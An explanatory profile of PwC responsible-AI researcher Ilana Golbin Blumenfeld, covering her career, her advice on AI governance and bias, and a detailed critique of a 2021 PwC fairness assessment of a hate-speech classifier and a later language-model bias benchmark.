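# Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld: career and work on responsible AI at PwC

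## Who is Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, and what posts has she held at PwC?

Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld is a data scientist at PwC, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting businesses. She leads its research on responsible AI, and has done so since 2018 according to her biographies. Responsible AI is PwC's name for the practices meant to keep an organisation's AI systems fair, explainable, robust, secure and accountable. She published as Ilana Golbin until about 2022.

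Her latest documented title is principal in Digital Assurance and Transparency, a PwC practice that examines clients' technology and the controls around it. The title appears in *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, a speaker biography for the 2025 New York edition of Advertising Week, a marketing-industry conference. The biography also lists her as a co-leader of AI in that practice and a member of PwC's AI leadership.

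Most public information about her career comes from biographies of this sort. Speakers or their employers usually write them, and organisers print what they receive. They are good evidence of her job titles, since colleagues would notice a mistake, but much poorer evidence of how much she contributed to any piece of work. The few better sources are a podcast in which she describes her job, a 2018 trade-press interview, and the author lists of dated papers.

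### What PwC is and what it sells

PwC is a network of national firms, each a separate legal entity, according to the closing notice of *Responsible AI* (2021), the PwC podcast episode with her. PwC says the US firm sells audit, assurance, tax and consulting services. The firms share some rules, including the Network AI Policy, a set of principles for developing and using AI both internally and for clients. She leads responsible AI work "globally", but her papers give a US address, and because the firms are separate, a global lead may only develop methods that the other firms can choose to adopt. Her biographies do not describe the role's authority.

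Responsible AI is both a set of practices and something PwC sells. In a survey report, PwC (2025) defined it as the practices and processes that help confirm that AI "is used responsibly, builds trust, and aligns with business goals". This definition is partly circular, and it covers business goals as well as ethics. PwC's sales page, *Responsible AI*, also combines the two. It includes questions about whether a client's AI projects are moving fast enough and what they return, along with questions about privacy and proof of legal compliance. Golbin Blumenfeld was more concrete in the podcast. She began with systems that already help decide who gets welfare benefits, loans or a job interview, and with the harm they can do now.

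The term "assurance" comes from accounting. It means an independent examination that gives others grounds to rely on a system or statement, such as the yearly audit of a company's accounts. In June 2025 PwC launched Assurance for AI, which applies this idea to AI systems, and advertised it as the first service of its kind (PwC, 2025). One of its related products is an AI Risk Report. According to PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems*, its staff prepare these reports under the standards of the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants.

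In the large US accounting firms, directors are senior employees, while partners and principals are owners and rank above them. Partners are usually licensed as certified public accountants, and principals come from other professions, such as engineering or data science. PwC seems to follow this usage. Its list of people at a TED event in Vancouver gives Jenn Kosar, from the audit and assurance business, as a partner and Jacob Wilson, whose background is in software and data engineering, as a principal. The conference Advertising Week lists Golbin Blumenfeld as "Partner" in a heading and "Principal" in the text below it. "Principal" is probably more accurate, and either title puts her above director.

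### From client analytics to responsible AI

In March 2021 Golbin Blumenfeld told the podcast's host that she had specialised in AI and machine learning for "just about a decade", which suggests she started around 2011. Her 2025 biography says she has more than fifteen years of experience, which suggests a start in 2010 or a little earlier. These approximate figures are roughly consistent, but neither shows when she joined PwC. Her biographies name no degree, and no reliable account of her university education has been found.

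Much of her client work was technical modelling and analysis with little connection to ethics. An undated profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, lists machine learning and simulation modelling for clients who were planning new services or trying to run their operations more efficiently. A simulation model imitates a system such as a market or delivery network on a computer, so that an analyst can compare the results of different choices. The profile also lists geospatial analytics, which is the analysis of data tied to places, and two responsible AI subjects, explainability and bias. It names no clients and describes no projects, so the scale of this work is unclear.

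She told the podcast that curiosity led her to responsible AI. As companies found new uses for machine learning, she wanted to know how the systems worked, how to explain them and what unintended consequences they had.

Her earliest dated title, from July 2018, is manager of PwC's "artificial intelligence accelerator". It appears in SiliconANGLE's *Decoding the black box of AI* (2018), a write-up of a video interview at an MIT symposium on data management. The article doesn't mention a global role, although her later biographies date it from 2018. She did discuss the same subject, speaking about how to build explainable models and, briefly, about a central auditing process for a company's AI. Quite possibly she was doing the work before she had the title.

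By March 2021 she had become a director in the emerging technology practice, and she said on the podcast that she led PwC's responsible AI work globally. This is the best evidence for the role because the recording is dated and she describes the job herself, though PwC produced it. *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (Singh, Rasekh and colleagues, 2021), a paper she co-wrote that August, also lists her in Emerging Technology. Three of her five co-authors worked at PwC centres in Mumbai and Shanghai, which is one of the few concrete signs of what "globally" meant.

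Sources give her unit different names. The IAPP places her in the "Advisory Emerging Tech Lab", while EqualAI calls her a director in "PwC Labs" in its notes to an undated podcast episode, *Ilana Golbin (PwC): Does sci-fi help or hinder AI understanding?* These seem to be names for one unit, or for closely related parts of it, rather than separate jobs.

The earliest dated work under her present name seems to be *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Tahaei, Kennedy and colleagues, February 2023), which proposed a 75-minute discussion session for CHI, a conference on how people use computers. She was the only one of the session's sixteen organisers who worked for an accounting or consulting firm. The others came from universities and from Nokia, Microsoft, IBM, Google and Meta.

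### The move to assurance

Golbin Blumenfeld moved from emerging technology to Digital Assurance and Transparency at some point between August 2021 and the autumn of 2025. She probably changed practice before becoming a principal, because her undated World Economic Forum author page, *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, describes her as a director in the new practice who also leads responsible AI research and development. The page's 2026 copyright line covers the whole website, so it does not show that she was still a director that year. No 2026 title for her has turned up.

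Neither she nor PwC has publicly described how the move changed her daily work, but the two practices do different work. The advisory practice builds systems for clients, while Digital Assurance and Transparency does assessments. O'Reilly (2019), a technology publisher and conference organiser, described the job of Anand Rao, a partner in the advisory practice, as leading the design and deployment of AI and other analytical systems. In a profile published by PwC, a Digital Assurance and Transparency partner describes his field as risks and controls for emerging technology, including AI, and his work as assessing clients' internal controls and reporting on them.

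The wording of her biographies shifted in the same direction. The older ones describe her as "applying" machine learning to clients' needs, and the 2025 one describes her as "building and assessing" AI for clients and for PwC itself. The addition of "assessing" is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the shift and suggests that she took on assessment while continuing to build. Doing both would matter on any single job, because a firm that has built a client's model is badly placed to give an independent opinion on it.

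Her biographies do not credit her with Assurance for AI, which PwC launched a few months before the 2025 conference. Advertising Week says she advises governments, policy makers and regulators on AI, again without naming any of them.

### Colleagues

Several people at PwC have led AI or responsible AI efforts, and it is easy to credit one of them with another's work. Rao was the senior figure during Golbin Blumenfeld's years in emerging technology. In 2019 he was a partner in the advisory practice and innovation lead for its data and analytics group, and by August 2021 he was PwC's global AI leader. He was therefore responsible for AI as a whole, while she was responsible for responsible AI. She is listed first on *Responsible AI*, a primer for lawyers that she wrote with Rao and others (Golbin, Rao and colleagues, 2020). Rao has since left PwC for Carnegie Mellon University.

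Credit is hardest to assign for PwC's Global Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of frameworks, processes, software tools and services meant to take a client from strategy to a working system. According to PwC's page *Bahar Sateli*, Sateli co-led the toolkit's development, and it won an award from CogX, a British technology festival. *Ilana Golbin*, an undated speaker page for the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing, describes Golbin Blumenfeld as leading PwC's global efforts to develop "frameworks, perspectives, and tools" for responsible AI. Both descriptions can be true, but the claim that Sateli co-led the toolkit is more specific, so the toolkit should not be credited to Golbin Blumenfeld alone.

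Maria Axente held the equivalent post in Britain. IAPP's *Maria Axente* describes her as the former responsible AI lead for PwC's UK firm and its clients, and then as PwC's head of AI public policy and ethics, a job that includes representing the company in policy debates. The IAPP lists her and Golbin Blumenfeld as speakers in the same 2025 session in the UK, on AI safety practice and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023.

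Kosar's job is the closest to Golbin Blumenfeld's present post. PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI* (November 2025) introduced Kosar as US AI Assurance Leader, responsible for bringing AI into the US firm's own audit and assurance business and for helping clients adopt responsible AI practices. Golbin Blumenfeld co-leads AI within one practice on the assurance side and is separately responsible for research, developing the methods that people like Kosar then use. Their titles suggest this division, but PwC has published no chart of who reports to whom. The US firm's chief AI officer, listed by PwC for the Vancouver event as Dan Priest, runs AI for the firm as a whole.

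### Honours, certification and teaching

The honour mentioned most often in her biographies is her place on the 2020 list of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", compiled by Lighthouse3, a research and advisory firm in Oakland, California. The firm's chief executive, Mia Shah-Dand, started the list in 2018 in response to technology leaders who complained that they could not find accomplished women in the field, according to Northeastern University's *She was named one of the 100 most brilliant women in AI*.

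The 2020 edition sorted its names into categories, and Rutgers' *2020 “100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics” List Includes Britt Paris* mentions one of them, "Roles and Rights". Lighthouse3 wrote in its announcement that it gave priority to underrepresented groups and had looked for women outside the United States and Europe, and that more than half of the names were new. So the list was partly an effort to widen the field, and it did not rank anyone's research.

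Lighthouse3's announcement names Sateli as one of the new "bright stars" but does not mention Golbin Blumenfeld. It refers readers to a separate report for all hundred names, so the evidence for her place on the list comes from her own biographies. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since the claim is easy to check. It is less clear how Lighthouse3 chose the hundred in 2020. Women in AI Ethics, the initiative that now publishes the list, named a committee of six for the 2022 edition, including Shah-Dand, and barred committee members from appearing on the list. Nothing shows that the same procedure applied in 2020.

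Her biographies also say she was recognized in Forbes as one of fifteen leaders advancing ethical AI. Mark Minevich, an outside contributor to Forbes, compiled the list, so it is his own selection and not an award from the magazine.

Certified Ethical Emerging Technologist is a qualification from CertNexus, a company that sells technology certificates. CertNexus issues it to people who pass an exam on recognising and reducing ethical risks in data-driven technology. It shows that Golbin Blumenfeld knows the material, but not how good her research or her advice to clients is.

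The claim that she has been a visiting lecturer at MIT has the least support of anything in the record. It appears only on the Grace Hopper speaker page, at the end of a sentence about conferences and panels. The 2025 biography omits it, and no MIT source confirms it. The phrase could mean an appointment or just one or two guest lectures, which would be ordinary for someone in her job. Her teaching of privacy professionals is better documented, because the IAPP, which ran the events, lists sessions called "AI for Privacy Professionals" in 2021 and 2022 and a training forum on AI governance in 2023.

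## What does she say organisations should do about AI risk?

Golbin Blumenfeld advises organisations to ask whether they should build an AI system before they start, to make someone answerable for it, and to have people who did not build it check the work. She explained this most fully on the March 2021 PwC podcast.

In July 2018, she told SiliconANGLE that companies need a chain of responsibility for what their AI decides. She suggested judging each use by its "criticality", meaning how badly it could hurt someone. She also suggested looking at "vulnerability", meaning how willing customers are to use the technology and accept its decisions. She also argued on commercial grounds, saying that central controls were the best way to get AI widely adopted.

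### Present risks and the sources of bias

When the podcast's host opened by asking whether responsible AI meant stopping robots from killing everyone, Golbin Blumenfeld talked instead about AI's present-day role in decisions about welfare, loans, jobs and, in a few places, who got vaccines. She said that taking people out of such decisions does not make the decisions fair, because people still create the data and decide how far to rely on the result.

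Bias can come from the data. *What is fair when it comes to AI bias?*, which she and Rao wrote in 2019 for PwC's management magazine strategy+business, gives the example of a company that has rarely hired women. A model that learns from its hiring records may go on rejecting women. On the podcast, she said that facial recognition mostly works less well on black faces than on white ones. The host suggested that this was only a design fault, since a company could collect enough varied faces. "Not necessarily", she replied. She said that developers often don't know where their data came from, and that academics had assembled many of the open collections of faces for research without trying to balance them.

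Developers are another source of bias, because they tend to test a product on people who look like themselves. The harm an error does also depends on the setting. A face-matching error is a nuisance when it keeps a phone locked, but it can put an innocent person under suspicion when the police rely on it.

*Comprehensive AI governance needed* (Bonduelle, Enkhtur et al., 2020) tells a fictional story about a system that fails outside the setting it was made for. Golbin Blumenfeld was one of the paper's seven authors, who came from PwC and the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. In the story, an engineer trains a walking-support device indoors on more than a hundred young volunteers. He then tests it outdoors on wet ground with a 92-year-old man, who falls and never walks again.

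She dislikes the term "bias free" and prefers "bias aware", because she doesn't believe anyone can remove bias entirely. She gives little argument for this on the podcast, but she and Rao give one in the 2019 article. They wrote that there are at least 20 mathematical definitions of fairness, and that satisfying one means violating some part of the others. A college can hold every applicant to the same test scores, or it can make allowance for those from poor schools, but it can't do both. This is a good reason to think that no system will satisfy everyone's idea of fairness, but a weaker reason to think that a company can't eliminate bias as measured by the one definition it has chosen.

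Measuring bias can conflict with protecting privacy. To check whether its model treats religious groups alike, a lender needs to know its applicants' religions, but privacy rules may restrict collecting that information. She called this a "delicate balance" on the podcast and offered no rule for striking it.

### The three lines of defence

Golbin Blumenfeld says organisations should start addressing AI risk before they write any code. Teams get excited about what would be "cool", she said, and don't ask often enough whether they should build it or what could go wrong. If an organisation goes ahead, it should work out what data the system will use and which controls it needs, flag sensitive uses for stricter review, and decide who is ultimately responsible.

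To check AI systems, she applied the three lines of defence, a standard scheme in corporate risk management. It divides duties among those who build and run a system, those who review its risks, and those who audit the controls.

A hypothetical résumé-screening model shows how this could work. Suppose an employer trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions to choose which applicants get an interview.

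The first line is the recruiters and data scientists who build and run the model. They record where the data came from, choose a definition of fairness and test the model before release. Suppose the model passes 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The women's rate is about 67% of the men's, which is below the 80% set by the "four-fifths rule", a US rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. The team has to find out why before going further. After launch, the team has to keep testing the model, because the jobs and the applicants will change.

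The second line is a risk team that had no part in building the model. Its members repeat the tests on different data instead of trusting the first line's figures. They look for proxies, which are seemingly neutral facts that stand in for a protected attribute. PwC's *Understanding algorithmic bias and how to build trust in AI* gives the example of ZIP codes, which can stand in for race. The team also checks whether anyone plans to use the model for tasks it wasn't trained for, and it can send the model back.

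Internal auditors are the third line, and they may never test the model. They check whether the company's controls work: whether someone flagged the model as sensitive, whether the second-line review took place before launch, and whether anyone acted on the reviewers' objections. They might also find a screening tool that nobody reported. PwC's *Responsible AI and model testing*, an undated article that names Golbin Blumenfeld, Kosar and their colleague Rohan Sen, describes how this can happen. A human resources department that knows employment law well, but not how much testing an AI system needs, builds a hiring assistant by itself.

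By her account, the vast majority of applications lacked most of this structure in 2021. PwC's survey from that year fits with this, as 32% of 1,032 executives said their companies would work on the fairness of their algorithms that year.

### Why principles are not enough

Golbin Blumenfeld estimated on the podcast that well over 120 organisations had adopted ethical principles for AI, and said they were now trying to work out what to do with them. A few months later, in *9 ethical AI principles for organizations to follow*, Golbin and Axente (2021) counted more than 90 sets containing over 200 principles, which they reduced to nine. By August they had ten. In *Ethical AI*, Axente and Golbin (2021) did not explain the change, but conceded that the principles were hard to apply without more detail.

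Fairness illustrates the difficulty because every type of organisation in the June analysis prioritised it, yet the word means different things in different places. For hiring, the two authors contrasted the American approach, which compares selection rates across groups of applicants, with Britain's Equality Act, which prohibits direct and indirect discrimination whether a person or a machine is responsible. A company operating in both countries could adopt the principle "be fair" and still need two sets of tests.

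Golbin Blumenfeld also said on the podcast that most cloud providers were adding tools to measure bias, but that those tools probably did not use the definition of fairness that the customer would want, "because no one has told them what that means". A good score may therefore be based on a definition that the customer did not choose.

In the 2019 article, she and Rao said business leaders should make this choice with data scientists. They gave the example of a credit card company whose marketing team wants to issue as many cards as possible, while its risk team wants to avoid customers who won't pay. The company also wants to treat men and women fairly. No setting of the model fully satisfies both teams, so they have to compromise.

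In their 2021 articles, Axente and Golbin broadened their advice to include the people affected by a system. They said companies should find out what these people value and where those values conflict. Companies should also be able to trace each ethical decision to a human right and to one of their own stated values. This is more demanding than publishing a list of principles, but it doesn't settle whose values should prevail when job applicants and the employer disagree. Axente and Golbin recommended discussion, which leaves the final decision with the employer.

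She discussed cultural differences again on EqualAI's podcast in February 2022. According to EqualAI's summary, she explained how governing AI responsibly is partly a way of showing cultural sensitivity, and how science fiction can help with it. The summary doesn't include her explanation of how science fiction helps.

On the PwC podcast she also said that companies need governance designed for AI, and that rules written for data or privacy would not be enough. She did not want them to start from nothing, since many already had something to build on. The problem was that separate departments were each inventing their own practices. Companies still find it difficult to turn principles into working processes. That difficulty came first in the list of barriers to responsible AI in PwC's 2025 survey of 310 US business leaders.

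### General AI, generative AI and agents

Golbin Blumenfeld has said very little in public about more advanced AI. In March 2021, answering a question about killer robots, she said general AI was "a very far time away" and described it as robots becoming sentient and taking over the world. The term usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, which requires neither sentience nor a takeover, so her remark is a poor guide to what she expected of AI's abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that those abilities have grown quickly, as measured by the length of the tasks that leading models can complete about half the time.

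If Golbin Blumenfeld has given a later view on general AI, it was most likely in her 2025 IAPP session on the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration covers the most capable AI models and the possibility of catastrophic harm, so the subject may well have come up. Only the session's title is public, and no later statement by her on the subject has turned up.

Her name appears on PwC's advice about newer systems, but these texts are weaker evidence of her opinions than the podcast because they are company publications with several names attached or none. PwC's *Seven crucial actions for managing AI risks*, which drew on a 2023 survey, has no named author and lists her first among the people to contact. It deals with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. One concern that is new compared with 2021 is that a company may build on another firm's model without being able to see inside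 it, and so cannot work out why the model produced a particular answer. PwC advised companies to identify such systems and to find out which of their suppliers use generative AI.

PwC's *Unlocking value with AI agents* (2025) names her alongside Kosar and Sen. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by making decisions and taking actions, such as booking a flight or paying a refund. The article acknowledges that most existing governance programmes were not designed for agents. It therefore says companies should rank an agent's risk by both how much it can do on its own and how much harm a bad decision would cause. They should also give it only the access its task requires, so that an agent searching the web, for instance, cannot see customers' details.

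PwC's advice on human review is more realistic than a general call for human oversight. In its example, an airline's agent handles refunds, and a person must approve any above $200. Reviewers under pressure to work quickly may start skipping even easy checks, so the approval step no longer offers any protection. PwC recommends regularly comparing the agent's decisions with human decisions.

These texts repeat much of her 2021 position, including stricter review for riskier systems and clear ownership. The article on model testing also criticises a "push it into production" mentality, close to a phrase she had used on the podcast. But the articles on testing and agents leave out her earlier question of whether to build a system at all. They focus on adopting AI safely and quickly, and present good governance as a source of business value. That may reflect the purpose of PwC's marketing more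 than any change in her thinking.

### Does it work without outside enforcement?

All three lines of defence work for the same employer. If a harmful system is profitable and nobody outside the organisation is checking it, the second line can sign the forms and the auditors can confirm that the forms exist, allowing the system to go ahead. Golbin Blumenfeld has not answered this objection directly, but she has talked about several kinds of outside pressure.

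In 2021 she thought consumers were the main source of pressure on companies to do better without standards and regulations. Public opinion, she said, was harsh on products that did not work for everyone. This is plausible for phones and voice assistants, but much less so for the systems she began with. A rejected job applicant is not the employer's customer and may never learn that a model was involved, and someone claiming welfare can't switch to another provider.

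She also pointed to standards bodies, which were starting to turn principles into requirements with examples. Such standards help companies that want to behave well, but companies don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. She expected more regulation after the change of administration in Washington that year, and wanted companies to prepare before it arrived.

Bonduelle and colleagues were franker about incentives in the 2020 paper, writing that AI failures had so far done companies little lasting financial or reputational damage. They expected regulators to tighten the rules, and saw a possible role for independent certifiers. Their story about the walking device was written to promote good governance by companies. In its happier version, the engineer governs his AI carefully but an accident still happens, and the mayor then requires a licence to wear the device.

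New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of hiring tools, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an online compliance guide. The guide reports that a Comptroller's audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective".

The audits may be too weak. In NYU's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the university's Center for Responsible AI, warned of "fairwashing", in which a tool that is little better than chance passes an audit. This can happen because the law's central measure divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. A tool that picked applicants at random would select every group at about the same rate, so it would score close to a perfect 1.

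Still, the law has had some effect on PwC itself. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) reports the results of an outside audit, completed on 21 May 2026, of a hiring tool the firm uses. PwC reserved the right to argue that the law did not cover the tool, but it paid for the audit and published the results. The report uses the law's categories, which suggests PwC would not have done so without the law.

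PwC's later advice gives outsiders a larger role. In the article on model testing, PwC lists a wholly independent party among those who can test a system, and notes that some regulations require independent bias tests. PwC also offers to do this independent testing for a fee, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, although Golbin Blumenfeld was recommending a compulsory audit process inside companies in 2018, seven years before PwC launched Assurance for AI. Her internal controls would also help an outside examiner, who can check little if the company has kept no record of its data, tests and decisions. But an examiner hired by the company can usually only report problems, and it takes a regulator or a court to force the company to fix them.

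## What do her papers contribute to the assessment of AI systems?

Computer-science bibliographies list Golbin Blumenfeld as an author on five papers. Most of their contribution to assessing AI systems comes from the 2021 study of a hate speech classifier, which takes one system through a full set of checks. She is fifth of its six authors, and Rao is last. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior person. The paper is therefore better evidence of what her group at PwC could do than of what she did herself.

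CSAuthors, an index of computer scientists, lists three papers from 2019 to 2021 under her earlier name. As of May 2024, the dblp bibliography listed two more under her current name. No later paper has turned up.

### Explanations, law and two conference sessions

She was first author of the two earliest papers. Golbin, Lim and Galla (2019) argued in *Curating Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Business Stakeholders* that research on explaining AI had concentrated on a system's users and technical staff. Much of that research examined which inputs most influence a model, or why it made a particular decision. Executives who sponsor a system and regulators who oversee it have other needs. They proposed a framework of what each audience might require and applied it to an example from financial services. With a loan model, for instance, a rejected borrower may want to know what to change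 before applying again, while a regulator may want to know whether the bank rejects one group more often than another.

Golbin wrote the 2020 primer for lawyers with Rao, Ali Hadjarian and Daniel Krittman. The six-page paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on big data.

The papers from 2023 and 2024 propose discussion sessions at the CHI conference, and neither reports an experiment. She is thirteenth of sixteen authors on the 2023 paper, in which Tahaei and colleagues proposed mapping current research on responsible AI. They cited a survey in which the American public was more likely to value safety, privacy and performance, while people who work on AI were more likely to put fairness, dignity and inclusiveness first. An assessor may therefore choose to measure different qualities than the people affected by the system would choose.

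*Implications of Regulations on the Use of AI and Generative AI* (Constantinides, Tahaei and colleagues, 2024) proposed a second session, on regulation and generative AI, and reported that more than 100 people had attended the first. Golbin Blumenfeld is fifteenth of its sixteen authors. The proposal also reviewed research on the tools that assessors use, which found that data scientists often struggled to understand the charts that explanation software produced and that less experienced staff tended to rely on a narrow set of fairness measures.

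### A checklist turned into measurements

In 2020 an expert group set up by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It has seven requirements, including robustness, transparency and fairness, but does not specify how to measure them. Researchers had devised many measures of bias without connecting them to a full assessment. Singh and colleagues tried to make that connection by choosing measurements for some of the ALTAI requirements. They used accuracy for robustness, several bias tests for fairness, and two explanation tools for transparency. They covered environmental impact in a few lines, because the model was small enough to train on a laptop, and left the remaining requirements to later work.

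The system was a prototype that another PwC team had built to find hateful posts on social media. That team trained it on 34,220 English-language tweets and kept 3,803 for testing. The model turns each word into an embedding, a list of 300 numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. A small neural network then gives the tweet a score from 0% to 100% for the probability that it is hateful.

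The model classified 88% of the test tweets correctly. It missed 13% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones. The paper's results table lists 1,031 harmless and 2,502 hateful tweets, which add up to 3,533, not 3,803. The 1,031 is probably a typo for 1,301, which would make the total exact. If so, a program that called every tweet hateful would have been right about 66% of the time, because that is the share of test tweets that were hateful.

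That is a very high share of hate for ordinary social media. The data came from two public collections made for research on offensive language, so the label "hateful" probably covers a lot of plain swearing.

The assessors first looked for bias in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 0.39% of hateful tweets and 0.13% of harmless ones, and "white" was also much more common in the hateful tweets. A model trained on such data may treat the word "gay" as a sign of hate and flag harmless posts by gay people.

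The paper had much less evidence on religion. Judging by its percentages, the word "islam" appeared in only one training tweet. A wider search for religious references found a little over 40 tweets about Islam and about as many about Christianity. Singh and colleagues reported that Islam had a larger presence in the hateful tweets than Christianity, but the difference comes to roughly seven tweets.

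The search also recorded any mention of a group, regardless of whom the tweet attacked. It used a list of gendered words and software that recognises the names of nationalities and religious or political groups. One tweet about Hitler counted as a reference to Islam because its writer said Hitler had Muslims on his side.

Embeddings can bring in bias of their own because they come from huge amounts of web text. The assessors took 501 words that ought to be neutral between groups, such as "admirable" and "miserable". They measured how close each one was to words associated with men and women, with Islam and Christianity, and with three ethnic groups, which they represented by surnames. They then averaged the size of the gaps between groups, which was larger for religion than for gender. Because this average ignores the direction of each gap, it shows that the associations differ but not which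 group has the more negative ones.

### Changing who a sentence is about

The next check compared the model's scores for tweets that mentioned women with its scores for tweets that mentioned men. Hateful tweets scored 85.6% on average if they mentioned women and 80.4% if they mentioned men. For harmless tweets, the averages were 14.0% and 15.4%. But these were different tweets, so the gap may have nothing to do with gender. The abuse in the tweets about women may have been cruder.

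Swapping the gendered words within each tweet avoids this problem. If only "he" changes to "she", any change in the score must come from that word. Singh and colleagues said the model "favoured" a group when it was more confident of the right answer for that group's version. By this definition, the model favoured women if it scored an insult as more hateful, or a harmless remark as less hateful, when it was about a woman.

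The model favoured the female version in 55.9% of comments and the male version in 43.4%, and the score did not change in the remaining 0.7%. These figures count changes as small as a hundredth of a percentage point, so the gap may not reflect a clear preference. In the paper's example, changing "guy" to "gal" in an insult raised the score from 98.1% to 98.9%, which would make no difference to a moderator. The paper does not report how often a swap changed the model's decision.

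The assessors also wrote artificial sentences from templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and filled in each group in turn. This gives complete control over the wording, but the sentences may not resemble what people actually post. To summarise the results they used a counterfactual bias score, which can be written like this:

CB = Σ g(yᵢ) × (pᵢ − qᵢ)

The assessor picks a reference group, for example Muslims. For each sentence i, pᵢ is the model's score when the sentence is about that group, and qᵢ is its average score when the same sentence is about the other groups. The label yᵢ is either hateful or harmless, and g(yᵢ) is +1 for hateful sentences and −1 for harmless ones. Σ adds up the results for all the sentences. A positive total means the model favours the reference group, in the sense used above.

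With Islam as the reference group, the paper reports a value of −0.0067, which suggests that the model slightly favours Christianity. However, the average scores differ by much more. The last two columns here are calculated from those averages and are not in the paper.

| Type of sentence | Islam | Christianity | Difference, in points | After applying g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 15.6% | 11.2% | +4.4 | −4.4 |
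| Hateful | 67.9% | 63.5% | +4.4 | +4.4 |

The model scores sentences about Islam 4.4 points higher whether they are harmless or hateful. The formula gives these two differences opposite signs, so they cancel when there are equal numbers of harmless and hateful sentences. Rounding or slightly unequal numbers could account for the remaining −0.0067.

Gender shows the opposite effect. The differences between men and women were only 0.5 points for harmless sentences and 0.2 for hateful ones, but both favoured men, and the reported value was 0.0737, eleven times the value for religion. A manager who used this measure to decide what to fix would start with gender and might never get to religion, which is almost certainly the wrong order.

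The formula usefully tests whether the model separates hateful from harmless sentences equally well for both religions. Here it does, and the average scores for hateful and harmless sentences are 52.3 points apart for each. But a platform removes posts that score above some cut-off, so if everything about Islam scores a few points higher, more harmless posts about Islam will be removed. The platform will also catch more hateful posts about Muslims, but that does not help the people whose harmless posts it removed.

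Singh and colleagues noticed the pattern in the averages and wrote that the model seemed to treat all talk of Islam as more hateful. Someone who saw only the summary number would miss this pattern. Reporting the results for harmless and hateful sentences separately would solve the problem without extra work.

### Which words drove the scores

For transparency, the assessors used two common tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME explains one prediction at a time. It removes various combinations of words from a tweet, records how the score changes, and estimates a weight for each word. In one tweet, "filthy" and "sick" moved the score towards hateful, while "vote" and "liberals" moved it away. SHAP credits each word with its average effect across different combinations of the other words. The assessors used it on many tweets and found that swear words affected the scores most.

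This fits the suspicion that the training labels mixed hate with swearing. A model that relies on swear words is likely to miss hate in polite language. The paper also raises the harder question of whether the model can tell "gay" in "I am gay" from "gay" used as an insult. A list of influential words cannot answer that, but the template sentences come closer to testing it. LIME and SHAP also produce the kind of explanation that Golbin and her co-authors said in 2019 was already getting most of the attention. A regulator would probably learn more from the comparisons between groups.

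The paper sets no pass mark for any of its checks and does not say whether anyone should use the classifier. It leaves fixing problems as a next step.

### How independent was the assessment?

The paper takes three levels of assessment from auditing. In a first-party assessment, a team examines a system that belongs to its own organisation but that the team did not build and has no stake in. In a second-party assessment, an outside contractor assesses the system for a customer, such as a bank that is thinking of buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of both the organisation and its customer, and checks the system against set criteria or standards. PwC staff assessed a PwC prototype, so the paper describes its own assessment as first-party.

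The title's use of "independent" is open to an obvious objection, because both teams worked for PwC, which sells advice on AI. The assessors also ran PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit on the model, so a paper showing the toolkit in use was good publicity however the model performed.

Singh and colleagues used a narrower meaning of independence, from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body for internal auditors. It requires assessors to be free from conditions that could stop them from doing their job impartially. Internal auditors protect their judgement by staying out of the work they check, and they normally report to the board so that the managers they criticise can't overrule them. The PwC assessors stayed out of the work they checked, since a separate team had built the model and they tested it without changing it. Singh and colleagues do not say whom the assessors reported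 to, or whether anyone could have stopped them from publishing.

They published an unflattering result about Islam, which counts in their favour. But the prototype had no paying customers, so criticising it did PwC little harm. A critical report on a product PwC was selling, or on a client's system PwC had helped design, would be much better evidence of independence.

Auditors of company accounts work under stricter rules than assessors of AI. US law, for example, limits the consulting that a firm may sell to a listed company whose accounts it audits. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, recommends professional standards, public registers of assessors, a complaints process and published disciplinary decisions. PwC prepares its AI Risk Reports under the AICPA's standards, but the 2021 paper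 was not a report of that kind.

So the objection holds against using the paper to prove to outsiders that the classifier was fair. It is weaker against first-party assessment as a way to find faults early, when assessors can see the data and developers can still change the model. Partnership on AI also advises governments to recognise both internal and external assurance.

### Language models and agents

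The classifier is long out of date, and researchers and platforms now often ask a large language model whether a post is hateful. The swapping method still works well on these models. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on 421 sentence templates, filling each with seven groups in turn. All four models scored above 95% on the full benchmark, averaged over hateful and harmless texts. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points.

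Wang and Song counted errors on hateful and harmless sentences separately, so the two kinds of error could not cancel out as they did in PwC's formula. They also showed how misleading it can be to compare error rates on different texts. A third model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical sentences, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Most of the errors involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed, and the benchmark includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups.

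The models also had to give reasons. Hy4 Preview attributed "I really can't stand women like you" to personal dislike, but classed the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably remove this difference. All four models came from Chinese companies, and the sentences were artificial and in English, so other models may do better or worse on real posts.

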